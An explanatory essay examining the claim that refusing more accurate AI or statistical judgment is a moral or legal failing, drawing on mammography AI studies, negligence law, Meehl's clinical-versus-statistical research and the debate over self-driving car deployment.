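# The Claim That Refusing Better AI Judgment Is a Moral or Legal Failing

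## What it means to say that refusing AI judgment is wrong

Some ethicists, lawyers and advocates argue that once an artificial intelligence (AI) system has better judgment than people at a task, refusing its judgment is a moral failing and may be legal negligence. They make this argument about self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and legal practice. Their opponents hold that a human being should make the final decision, even when the machine has the better record.

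Suppose an AI system draws a box around a small shadow on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist looks at the shadow, judges it to be ordinary tissue and clears the patient, but it is a tumour.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women after either an AI system or another radiologist had marked them. In 13 readings the reviewer dismissed a real cancer that the AI had marked, usually a small mass or a faint asymmetry, but no reviewer dismissed a real cancer that a human colleague had marked. The reviewers also dismissed 193 false alarms, some from the AI and some from colleagues. Their mistakes and corrections looked alike at the moment of decision, because in each case a radiologist saw a mark and disagreed with it.

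### Four acts of refusal

The radiologist in the example overruled the system. People who call it wrong to refuse AI often mean a different act, such as a regulator keeping a system off the market, a hospital declining to buy it, or a doctor leaving it switched off.

A regulator decides for all patients at once without examining any of them, so it has to rely mostly on how the AI system's average record compares with that of the doctors the system would assist or replace. A hospital decides for a particular population, and has to consider the costs of staff training and paperwork as well as the system's price. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that England's National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for adopting such a tool and regards 20 of them as legally necessary. A doctor who leaves an installed system off gives up information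 she could have had with little effort, while one who overrules it has considered that information and may also know facts about the patient that the system was not given.

An argument about one of these acts may therefore not apply to the others. A good average record might make a ban hard to defend without showing that any particular override was a mistake. A doctor's right to disagree with a machine does not excuse a hospital that never looked into buying one. The act most in dispute also varies by field. Nobody on board a driverless taxi is driving, so the dispute is mostly about whether to allow the cars on the road, and both sides cite safety figures for whole fleets. In legal practice, the more likely complaint is that a lawyer never ran an AI search, or ran one and rejected the answer.

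### Using and deferring

A duty to use is an obligation to make an AI system available or to consult it. A duty to defer is an obligation to follow its output when one's own judgment differs. Berz treats them as separate legal questions, and someone could owe one without the other. For example, many breast screening programmes require two radiologists to read each mammogram, but neither has to adopt the other's opinion; if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. A hospital could likewise discipline a radiologist for failing to consult the AI's report but leave her free to reject its findings.

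Other obligations allow a person to override the AI but require an extra step, such as looking again, writing down a reason or asking a colleague. These are not duties to defer as the term is used here.

Even if an AI's output is the best single piece of information a doctor has, it does not follow that she should defer to it. Once she has read the output, her own judgment includes it along with everything else she knows. Whether that informed judgment is more accurate than the output alone is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from task to task. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on AI tools for detecting melanoma, describes how doctors can be drawn from using AI to deferring to it. The reasoning is that doctors should act in their patients' interests, so they should rely on the most accurate information available,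 and if they regard the AI as the expert, they will struggle to justify ignoring it. But calling the AI the expert assumes that its output alone is more accurate than the doctor's informed judgment. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, describes it as unclear how much weight an algorithm's suggestion carries when a physician disagrees.

### What "superior" can mean

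In this debate, AI judgment is superior if the AI's output is, on average, more accurate or safer than that of the relevant humans on a stated task. Applying this definition requires specifying nearly all of its terms.

Whether an AI's judgment is better depends on which humans it is compared with. Working alone, the AI that Sossavi and colleagues tested caught 83.6% of cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 71.5% of healthy breasts (its specificity). The five radiologists who did the same initial reading averaged 84.3% and 84.5%, and the most sensitive of them scored 89.1% and 90.8%. So this AI was not more accurate than the average radiologist, though it was right in the 13 readings where the reviewer dismissed its mark. Another system might be more accurate than the average radiologist but less accurate than the best. Requiring every radiologist to follow it would then help the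 weaker readers and hold back the strongest. Berz makes the same point about the courtroom: a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the particular doctor in question, and developers rarely publish figures that would show whether it does.

An AI that is better on average can still be wrong in a particular case. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested an AI on Norwegian mammograms that two radiologists had already read. The 3% of examinations that the AI scored as most suspicious included 344 of 1,812 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds, after the radiologists have cleared the woman. The 70% that it scored as least suspicious included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had caught. In 12 of those 107, both radiologists had rated the image above 2 on a five-point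 scale of suspicion. When an AI and a radiologist disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which of them is right.

The claim that an AI is better than a doctor is different from the claim that an AI working with a doctor is better than two doctors, and each needs its own evidence. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI alone was right 74.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80.8% when a radiologist reviewed the AI's marks, but it was 85.0% when a radiologist reviewed another radiologist. By contrast, Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written case descriptions in which groups of AI systems beat 85% of doctors, and groups that combined humans and AI beat both.

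A test may also differ from ordinary use. In the experiment, 85 of the 220 women had cancer, whereas the researchers put the rate in ordinary screening at 0.6%. Of the 579 final decisions to flag a breast, 323 were correct, or 56%. When Sossavi and colleagues reweighted the results to the ordinary rate, the figure fell to 2.7% where the AI had read first and 3.0% where a human had. It fell only because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer in ordinary screening, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces many more wrong flags than correct ones. Radiologists may also be more watchful when they keep seeing tumours, and the researchers withheld the earlier mammograms that most screening programmes supply.

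A system's overall performance can hide worse performance for a particular group. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients need a diagnosis, and 100 of them belong to a group that was scarce in the system's training data.

| Patients | Doctors right | System right |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in the larger group | 810 (90%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 in the smaller group | 90 (90%) | 75 (75%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 930 (93%) |

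Following the system for everyone prevents 45 errors in the larger group and adds 15 in the smaller one. Following it only for the larger group would get 945 right, more than in either column, but this requires measuring the smaller group separately and being able to tell which patients are in it. If only the bottom row is published, a doctor who overrules the system for a patient in the smaller group will seem to be rejecting the better judge, even though she is more accurate than the system for patients in that group.

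### Negligence, the standard of care and custom

The legal version of the claim is usually about negligence. H2O's *Negligent Torts*, part of an online library of open law casebooks, defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care that results in injury or damage to property. The injured person has to prove four things by the greater weight of the evidence: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, harm occurred, and the breach caused the harm.

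The radiologist clearly owes a duty of care to the patient whose image she reads, but breach is harder to prove. The tumour proves that she was wrong, but as Berz explains, the law imposes liability for failing to make a reasonable choice, not for making the wrong one. The patient must therefore show that a reasonable radiologist would not have dismissed that mark on that image. Even a strong case on breach can still fail on causation, because the careless reading may have made no difference if the next screening round found the tumour while the same treatment would still work equally well.

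The moral and legal claims can differ, as when a radiologist overrules a machine on a whim and turns out to be right. She has harmed nobody, so there is nothing to sue over, but an ethicist could still say that she was wrong to take that risk with her patient.

The standard of care is the level of care that the law expects, and breach means falling below it. An old English judgment in H2O's *The Modern Negligence Standard* holds defendants to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence" rather than to each defendant's own judgment. Doctors are compared with an ordinary skilled member of their profession, so the radiologist's sincere confidence in her own eye does not protect her.

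Courts decide what the standard of care requires partly by looking to custom, meaning what members of a trade or profession ordinarily do. In most American negligence cases, following custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter. Medicine has been an exception. H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* states that professional custom itself sets the standard there. That exception may be weakening. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that in 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of US law, adopted a "reasonable physician" standard that custom informs but does not determine. English law takes a similar position. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and *Bolitho* (1997) added that the practice must have a logical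 basis.

A doctor who ignores AI can cite custom in her defense as long as her colleagues ignore it too, but custom can count against her once they start using it. Berz points out that the legal standard remains that of a reasonable person, while the conduct it requires changes with society's expectations. Some legal scholars can therefore predict that malpractice law will come to require the use of superior diagnostic machines without new legislation.

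### The norm of human final authority

Custom in the lawyer's sense is what people do, while a social norm also involves what they think people ought to do. Setman and Kelly (2020) describe norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in a community, and say that these rules can influence behaviour without being written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on the condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think people should. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a social norm on this account, because most people would do it whatever their neighbours did or thought. Unlike a law, a norm cannot be repealed by a vote, and unlike a personal moral conviction, it depends on what other people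 expect. Some norms last for generations and then collapse quickly, as the acceptance of smoking in public without asking did.

Human final authority is the norm that a person makes the final decision and may always overrule the AI. Its fullest statements come from medicine. According to *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance holds that humans should always retain final control over medical decisions. One doctor interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wants regulation to make clear that "the physician has the final say", and another says "AI is a tool, not a decision maker." *Governing the Unbound*, a paper on the role of a cardiology society, recommends that AI be "a supportive tool rather than a directive force". *Medicine Beyond Machines* calls human judgment "the final authority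 in clinical care" and suggests agreeing in advance when doctors should override the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey on remote emergency care, concludes that AI recommendations should stay advisory and easy to override.

These statements overlap but don't fully agree. The physicians in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* insist that final *responsibility* must remain with them, which is different from having the final say. A hospital could hold a radiologist answerable for every reading while giving her ten seconds to disagree with the machine. It is also not always clear which human has the authority. The World Health Organization's principle refers to humans and protects the autonomy of patients as well as doctors, while several of the others mention only the physician. A patient who trusts the AI over her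 own doctor and wants to act on its verdict would be exercising final human authority if it can belong to patients, but violating it if it belongs only to physicians.

On either reading, the norm allows a duty to use AI, since a doctor can be required to consult a system and still decide for herself. But it rules out a duty to defer, at least for the decisions that duty covers, because a person who must follow the system is not free to overrule it.

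## The moral argument for following the more accurate predictor

The argument for deferring to a more accurate machine is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, a professional forms an impression from the facts. In the statistical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table combines them, so anyone who applies it gets the same answer. Grove and Meehl recall in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that about 20 comparisons existed in 1954. After they corrected the scoring of one study, the statistical method had equalled or beaten the professionals in all of them.

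Some of the formulas that outperformed experts were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than his count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading a stack of test scores and forms. An equation that used only a school record and one aptitude test did about as well for women and better for men.

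William Grove and colleagues later gathered 136 such studies in a meta-analysis and published it in full in 2000. The studies covered medical diagnosis, parole, business failure and much else, and a few of the mechanical methods were early forms of AI. The formula never had more information than the professionals, and in most studies it had less. The researchers counted a result as roughly even if the gap was smaller than that between 50% and 60% correct. By Grove and Meehl's count, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the professionals. Those 8 had no obvious feature in common, and experienced professionals did little better than inexperienced ones. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods more accurate, but only "somewhat".

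Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg used 29 clinicians' ratings of personality tests to build an equation imitating each clinician. Every equation diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated because it weighed the same facts the same way each time. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, presents evidence that a formula can beat intuition even when it gives every factor equal weight.

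### From a finding to an obligation

In *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules* (2002), Dawes argues from this record that professionals have a duty to defer. A statistical prediction rule is any fixed procedure of the kind Meehl studied. Dawes observes that professionals often believe they must exercise judgment when a decision is critical to someone else's life, and that some use a rule only to educate their intuition. He writes that, at least in psychology, professionals should instead use a well-validated rule wherever it is superior to professional judgment, "totally absenting themselves from the prediction".

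Grove and Meehl cite Thomas Aquinas's view that to love someone is to will that person's good, and conclude that a professional with power over someone's future must use the method most likely to get the decision right. In their view, a therapist who prefers a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the client for the therapist's own emotional ends. They call the objection that statistics dehumanize people "an immorality behind a moral mask".

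Put together, these claims make an argument in six steps:

1. The professional makes the decision for another person's benefit.
2. She should therefore use whichever available method is most likely to benefit that person.
3. The more accurate method of prediction is the one most likely to do so.
4. For this kind of decision, the rule predicts more accurately than she does.
5. When she disagrees with the rule, she cannot pick out its mistakes well enough to improve on it.
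6. So overruling the rule makes a bad outcome more likely, and it needs a justification that accuracy cannot supply.

The first step fits a doctor better than a parole board. A board that keeps someone in prison is mainly protecting other people, so it must owe the duty to predict well to them, or to the taxpayers Grove and Meehl often mention. The step does not apply to a patient who ignores an AI's advice about her own body. She may be unwise, but this argument gives no reason to think she wrongs anyone.

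The second step assumes that the person is owed only a good outcome. They might also be owed a decision from a human who can explain it and answer for it. This objection is part of the case for human final authority. Grove and Meehl reply to part of it by separating how a decision is made from how the patient is told. A doctor who chooses penicillin because studies favour it can still be kind when she tells the patient.

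Step 3 is weaker than it looks because a prediction alone does not determine what to do. Suppose a rule puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10% and recommends a biopsy only above 20%. If she regards a missed cancer as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, she should have the biopsy at any chance above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A doctor who orders it can reject the rule's recommendation while accepting its prediction. Two patients with the same prognosis can reasonably choose different treatments, even though, as Grove and Meehl point out, anyone who chooses a treatment relies on some prediction about its effects.

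Step 4 has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is more mixed than the slogan "formulas beat experts" suggests. In nearly half of the 136 studies, neither method clearly won. Grove and Meehl count such ties in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. That is a good reason for a hospital to adopt the formula, but it does not show that a doctor who disagrees with it is harming her patient. The studies also tested particular formulas on particular tasks, so their results can't be assumed to hold for a new AI system.

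A common objection to the fourth step is that averages don't apply to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl answer with a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose a six-chamber revolver with either one live round or five. He would be foolish to say that the odds don't matter because he is only playing once. They concede that it can be hard to decide which average to use. An insurer could estimate a man's chance of dying this year from his age alone, then raise the figure for a damaged heart valve and lower it for a daily five-mile walk. Each figure is correct for the group it describes. A doctor who says "my patient is different" may mean that the rule has put the patient in too broad a group, and sometimes she will be right.

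### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the best-known challenge to step 5. A sociologist has an equation that gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. She learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. She should ignore the equation. The researchers who built it left out broken legs because such injuries are rare, but there are many kinds of rare facts, and together they may affect a large number of people.

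Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it helps most professionals. A hip cast is plain to see, and everyone knows it keeps a person at home. A parole board that thinks it has found a special circumstance is usually unsure both of the fact and of what follows from it. Grove and Meehl also argue that any difference in overall accuracy between a professional and the formula must come from the cases where they disagree, because both are right equally often where they agree. If professionals were usually right in the cases of disagreement, they would beat the formula overall. They don't, so their departures from it must tend to be mistakes.

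This argument needs some qualification. Where the two methods tied, the professionals' departures from the formula were right about as often as they were wrong. The argument also counts professionals who never saw the formula's answer, and who therefore disagreed with it without overruling it. Grove and Meehl also recognise that many disagreements involve no special fact, only a professional weighing the ordinary facts inconsistently. Sound overrides could be hidden among a larger number of these disagreements. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two, and recommended that professionals set a high threshold for overruling the formula. Later experiments on people who overrule AI bear directly on this question.

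In an invented example, a rule gives yes-or-no diagnoses for 1,000 patients and is right about 800. A doctor disagrees with the rule in 40 cases because she has a specific fact that looks decisive, and she is right in 30 of them. She disagrees in another 160 cases only because she has a different impression, and she is right in 64 of those.

| When the doctor overrules | Overrides | Rule's errors corrected | New errors | Total right |
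|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Only on a decisive fact | 40 | 30 | 10 | 820 |
| On a decisive fact or an impression | 200 | 94 | 106 | 788 |
| Only on an impression | 160 | 64 | 96 | 768 |

If a person answering yes-or-no questions overrules the predictor in a share *d* of all cases and is right in a share *h* of those, accuracy changes by *d* × (2*h* − 1). Overruling therefore helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrules. She does not have to be more accurate than the predictor overall.

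The doctor in the third row has corrected 94 of the rule's errors, more than three times as many as in the second row, and may remember every one of them, but she is still less accurate than the rule. Banning her from overriding it would add 12 correct diagnoses. Limiting her overrides to decisive facts, if the hospital could do that, would add 32. The last row shows the risk that worried Grove and Meehl. Results could get worse if they persuaded professionals to distrust decisive facts, such as a broken leg, without reducing the professionals' inconsistency.

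The threshold should also rise with the quality of the rule. An 84% chance means odds of 5.25 to 1 that the professor will go out. To reverse the prediction, a new fact has to be more than 5.25 times as common on nights when he stays in as on nights when he goes. A hip cast easily meets that threshold. If looking tired is twice as common on nights when he stays in, it lowers his chance of going to about 72%, and the sociologist should still expect him at the cinema. If the rule gave a 99% chance, the new fact would have to be more than 99 times as common on nights when he stays in.

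So the fifth step is sometimes false, even for a professional whose unaided judgment is worse than the rule's. The argument supports a strong presumption against overruling the rule, but not Dawes's demand that professionals remove themselves entirely. Dawes could answer that people who are allowed to make exceptions will make too many. That would justify a ban on exceptions wherever nobody can hold people to the second row of the table, but the claim that they will make too many needs evidence from each setting.

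### Expert robots

Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, apply similar reasoning to machines that are much harder to understand than Meehl's formulas. Their main example is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then adapted it for medicine. Watson's programmers could read its code but could not predict its answers, because the answers also depended on a huge and changing body of text.

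Millar and Kerr compare machine performance with human expertise, which experts cannot reduce to rules. The sociologist Harry Collins found that scientists often cannot repeat an experiment from published instructions and have to learn it by working beside someone who has done it. Millar and Kerr suggest that if nobody can fully explain a machine's performance by its code either, people may one day have reason to call it an expert instead of a tool.

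Millar and Kerr then appeal to what they call the "normative pull" of evidence-based practice. Doctors already hold that they should choose treatments by their measured results, even when nobody fully understands why a treatment works. If equally good evidence showed that a robot diagnosed better than doctors, those doctors would struggle to explain why they should keep control of diagnosis. Keeping it could mean knowingly accepting worse results for patients. Millar and Kerr conclude that people should sometimes delegate decisions to robots that consistently perform better, especially when time is short. Winning a quiz show does not establish that a robot consistently performs better in medicine.

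The comparison with human experts also makes the broken-leg test harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a hip cast is on Burgess's list of 21 facts, but a doctor who notices something unusual about a patient may be unable to tell whether an opaque system has already used it. She would count the fact twice by overruling a system that had used it, but she may be the only one who can prevent the mistake if it had not. If the system showed which facts it had used, a strict duty to defer would be less necessary, because doctors could overrule it only because of facts it had missed.

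Kerr later argued for keeping doctors involved, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), written with Froomkin and Pineau. They expect a superior system to create legal and ethical pressure to delegate diagnosis, and allow that a doctor who overrules it may lower the patient's chances. But they worry that if machines make nearly all diagnoses, the records used to check and improve them will contain little independent human judgment, and a repeated error could go unnoticed. Steps 1 and 2 consider only the current patient. A policy that is slightly worse for her might be better for later patients. A defender of the argument could reply that this uses her as a means to their benefit, which is the charge Grove and Meehl made against the sentimental therapist.

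### Whether an AI can be an authority

Philosophers discuss the same dispute as a question about epistemic authority, the standing of someone whose beliefs others have reason to adopt. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, argues that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons on the matter. The rival view treats the authority's belief as strong evidence that the person should weigh with everything else they know.

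Applied to AI, the first view leads to something like Dawes's rule. It is appealing because someone who follows a better judge only when the answer seems plausible loses part of the benefit. The second view allows exceptions like the broken leg. In practice, the choice between them depends on the same figure as the table: how often a person is right when she departs from the better judge. If that is less than half the time, even someone who weighs all the evidence should give her own disagreement little weight.

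A source can also be reliable without having authority over people. A thermometer measures fever better than a hand on the forehead, and a nurse who ignores it may fail her patient, but she has not disobeyed it. The philosopher Seumas Miller describes institutional authority as morally and institutionally legitimate power over another person, and asks whether robots could ever have it, rather than just control what happens.

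If a doctor has a duty to defer to a more accurate AI, she owes that duty to her patient, and the AI's accuracy is only the reason for it. The patient can therefore release her from it, at least where nobody else bears the risk, if he has heard both opinions, understands that the AI has the better record and still wants to follow the doctor's.

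## The argument that delaying or refusing safer self-driving cars is wrong

Some of the harshest charges against people who refuse AI concern self-driving cars, because driving nearly always puts other people at risk. A driver's mistake can kill a pedestrian who had no say in who or what was steering, and the driver cannot accept that risk on the pedestrian's behalf. A patient, by contrast, may release her doctor from a duty to follow a machine's advice if nobody else bears the risk.

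In an essay written around 2014, the philosopher Don Howard argued that any delay of driverless cars by designers, manufacturers, regulators or consumers would be "a moral failing on a monumental scale". Road crashes were killing about 1.24 million people a year worldwide, mostly because drivers were drunk, tired, angry, inattentive or badly trained. Howard expected driverless cars to bring that number close to zero, and he argued that people who could prevent the deaths but delayed would be responsible for them. He added that the cars would give blind and disabled people independence and help to revive city centres where shops had closed for lack of parking.

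Howard believed that engineers had already solved the basic technical problems, and he cited Volvo's promise to have autonomous cars in showrooms by 2018. But nobody sold driverless cars in 2014, so nobody could have saved a million lives by buying one then. His argument supports only the conditional claim that if safer cars are available, holding them back leads to more deaths.

The argument applies differently depending on who delays or refuses the cars. A company or regulator that delays them decides for everyone who might have used them. A consumer who declines to ride in one may take the bus instead and endanger nobody, but one who keeps driving continues to put others at risk.

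### Companies that hold back a product

In May 2016 a driver died in a Tesla running on Autopilot, a system that could steer and brake but needed human supervision. The cycling site road.cc called this the first such death. According to Core77's *Elon Musk Explains Why Delaying Autopilot Would be Immoral*, the magazine Consumer Reports then asked Tesla to disable hands-free operation until it was safer. Musk (2016) refused in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, writing that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it simply for fear of bad press or lawsuits.

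This is a narrower claim than Howard's. Musk condemned a company that withholds a life-saving product to protect itself, not one that delays the product to test it. The principle is plausible, but his evidence was weak. He noted that Americans suffered one road death for every 89 million miles driven, and that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice that distance. At that rate, driving twice the distance would result in about two deaths on average. A system as dangerous as the average driver would have at most one death about 41% of the time, so a single known death could not show that Autopilot was safer.

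Drivers may also fail to meet the condition "when used correctly." In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that ordinary people will not supervise a reliable machine for long. (This is Mark Howard, not the philosopher Don Howard.) Once a car handles nearly everything, its driver stops paying attention and may need from 2 to more than 30 seconds to understand what is happening when the car hands back control. The driver who died in May 2016 had not followed Tesla's guidelines. A company deciding whether to release a system should consider how safe it will be when used by the people who buy it, including those who will misuse it.

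Sparrow and Howard conclude that the safest driverless car to sell is one that needs no supervision. They also hold that driverless cars do not have to be perfect, but that selling them is unethical until they are safer than human drivers.

### Regulators that wait for a better car

How much safer the cars should be before regulators allow them was the subject of a 2017 study at RAND, an American research institute. Its authors, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared a policy of allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with a policy of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios they examined:

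| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Driverless cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| US lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars also become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. In their full report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves found no conditions under which waiting saved more lives in the long term. At best, waiting saved about as many lives as introducing the cars early.

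In a simplified calculation, the deaths that driverless cars prevent in a year equal the deaths expected without them, multiplied by the share of miles they cover and by their safety advantage. With 37,000 expected deaths, the cars save 185 people if they cover 5% of miles and are 10% safer, and 26,640 if they cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer. Slightly safer cars therefore save few people at first. Nearly all the benefit comes from reaching the later stage sooner, assuming that early sales help the cars to spread and their software to improve.

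The argument's weak point is its assumption about how fast the cars will spread and improve. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) state that the model does not predict these rates. Users supply them, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Kalra and Groves thought waiting could match early introduction only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which seemed implausible to them.

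The robotaxi company Waymo has about 3,000 vehicles and reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers in its cities, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. If that figure holds up, Waymo has, without selling cars to the public, reached a level of safety that Kalra and Groves called nearly perfect, though only in the places where it chose to operate. This weakens the 2017 case for releasing barely safer cars. It also gives more reason to expand Waymo's service now, since its cars would be much more than 10% safer.

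Kalra did not recommend the 10% threshold. She warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly safer and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the research.

### The comparison with a drug trial

In December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in a *New York Times* essay that Waymo's record made the rapid expansion of driverless cars a "public health imperative". Medical researchers sometimes stop a trial early because a treatment is working so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo, and Slotkin thought the results for driverless cars were that clear. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes this comparison in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. The comparison spread quickly, and *Social robots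 that save lives*, an essay from the investment firm a16z, puts it as "Human driving is a placebo; self-driving is the drug."

Schneier sets Slotkin's essay beside the opposite argument, by a co-author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. That writer says that a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been stopped, and that a company testing a cancer drug can't escape the rules by pointing out that cancer would have killed people anyway.

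The objection is mistaken about what stops a trial, since patients die in cancer trials and researchers ask whether more die with the drug than without it. But it is right that trials have protections robotaxis lack. Volunteers agree to take part, researchers usually assign treatments at random, and independent experts can watch the results as they come in. Unlike passengers, who choose to ride, pedestrians do not choose to share a street with Waymo's cars. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes the engineer Henry Liu, who complains that he has seen no unbiased analysis and that Waymo controls which data it releases. Waymo disputes this and points to the crash data it publishes.

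Lack of consent alone can't rule out robotaxis, because pedestrians never agreed to share the street with human drivers either, and the same objection would rule out ordinary taxis. Lack of consent is a better argument for public control over the terms on which robotaxis operate and for independent checks of their safety data.

Another limit of Slotkin's comparison is that it does not support a ban on human driving. Researchers who stop a trial early offer the treatment to the placebo group, but they do not force anyone to take it. A regulator could follow their example by letting robotaxis expand.

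### Killing and failing to save

In Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026), the television journalist John Stossel argued that politicians who slow the arrival of self-driving cars have blood on their hands, because human-driven cars kill about 100 Americans every day. He interviewed Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator who wants to require a human driver in every vehicle for hire. Stossel told him that the requirement would kill more people than three notorious serial killers, who together murdered about 80.

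Unlike a serial killer, a senator who keeps robotaxis off the road neither intends nor causes deaths, since other people do the driving that kills. But he also differs from a bystander, who only fails to help. The senator stops someone else from helping, which is more like turning away a lifeboat. How much blame he deserves depends on what he knows about robotaxis and why he blocks them.

Sepulveda gave two reasons. He doubted that a person would be worse than a machine, which is a question of evidence. He also wanted to save the jobs of more than 100,000 drivers, and suggested that Waymo pay for the disruption. If the machine is safer, acting on the second reason would expose passengers and pedestrians to extra danger to protect other people's wages. The payment he suggested could protect those wages without that danger.

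But Stossel exaggerates the harm. One state's rule for taxis can't cause 100 deaths a day, because most of those deaths involve other vehicles or happen in other states. His charge also applies to politicians who delay deployment because of a known defect. Waymo issued a recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses, and a regulator who had required a fix before deployment would have done nothing wrong.

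The difference between killing and failing to save also seems to count against the people who deploy the cars. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city next year, and driverless cars would kill 90. The driverless cars might save 40 of those 100 people but kill 30 who would otherwise have lived. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save two, so it may seem wrong to let a machine kill 30 people to save 40.

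But the surgeon picks out a particular person and uses his death to help others. The city does not know in advance who will be among the 30 or the 40, and nobody benefits from the deaths of the 30. If the danger is evenly spread, every pedestrian's risk falls by a tenth. Keeping human drivers also involves killing. Patients whom a drug company fails to save are killed by cancer, but a city that licenses human drivers permits the risk that they will kill pedestrians, just as it would permit the risk from machines.

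### Cheaper ways to save the same lives

Zipper, a transport researcher, objects that self-driving cars may be a poor way to reduce deaths even if each trip is safer, because they could make car travel so pleasant that people do much more of it. If the cars were 20% safer but total driving rose by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If they were 90% safer, total driving could increase almost tenfold and there would still be fewer crashes. The objection is therefore stronger against the barely safer cars in the RAND study than against cars as safe as Waymo claims its own are.

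Zipper also lists measures that already work, such as speed cameras, devices that stop cars from speeding, roundabouts, narrower lanes, protected bicycle lanes, and more buses and trains. He reports that Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a full year without a cyclist or pedestrian death. The New Republic adds that the promise of saving tens of thousands of lives each year depends on most human driving ending. American roads have fewer than 4,000 robotaxis, compared with 285 million registered vehicles.

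These are good reasons for a government not to treat robotaxis as its road safety policy, and not to delay building roundabouts while it waits for them, but they don't make a strong case for a ban. As Zipper says, a city can pursue several measures at once, and letting a private company run taxis need not take money from street lights.

If any delay in preventing road deaths makes a politician morally responsible for them, then so does every vote against cheaper measures such as speed cameras or lower speed limits. Those who blame politicians for delaying driverless cars must either accept that conclusion or explain why only driverless cars create a duty to prevent deaths without delay.

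### The passenger who declines

Howard included consumers among the guilty, and many are reluctant to ride in self-driving cars. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in one. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin's interviewer said she wanted a human to be able to intervene in a dangerous situation. Slotkin said it was natural to fear what one can't control, but compared it to the confidence of people who think they can drive after two drinks.

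Slotkin may be right that the fear is a mistake, but a woman who refuses a robotaxi and takes the train imposes no extra risk on pedestrians. If she takes a human-driven taxi instead, she does impose extra risk, provided the robotaxi is safer for people outside it. The moral case against her depends on how she travels instead, which Howard overlooks in making a general charge against consumers.

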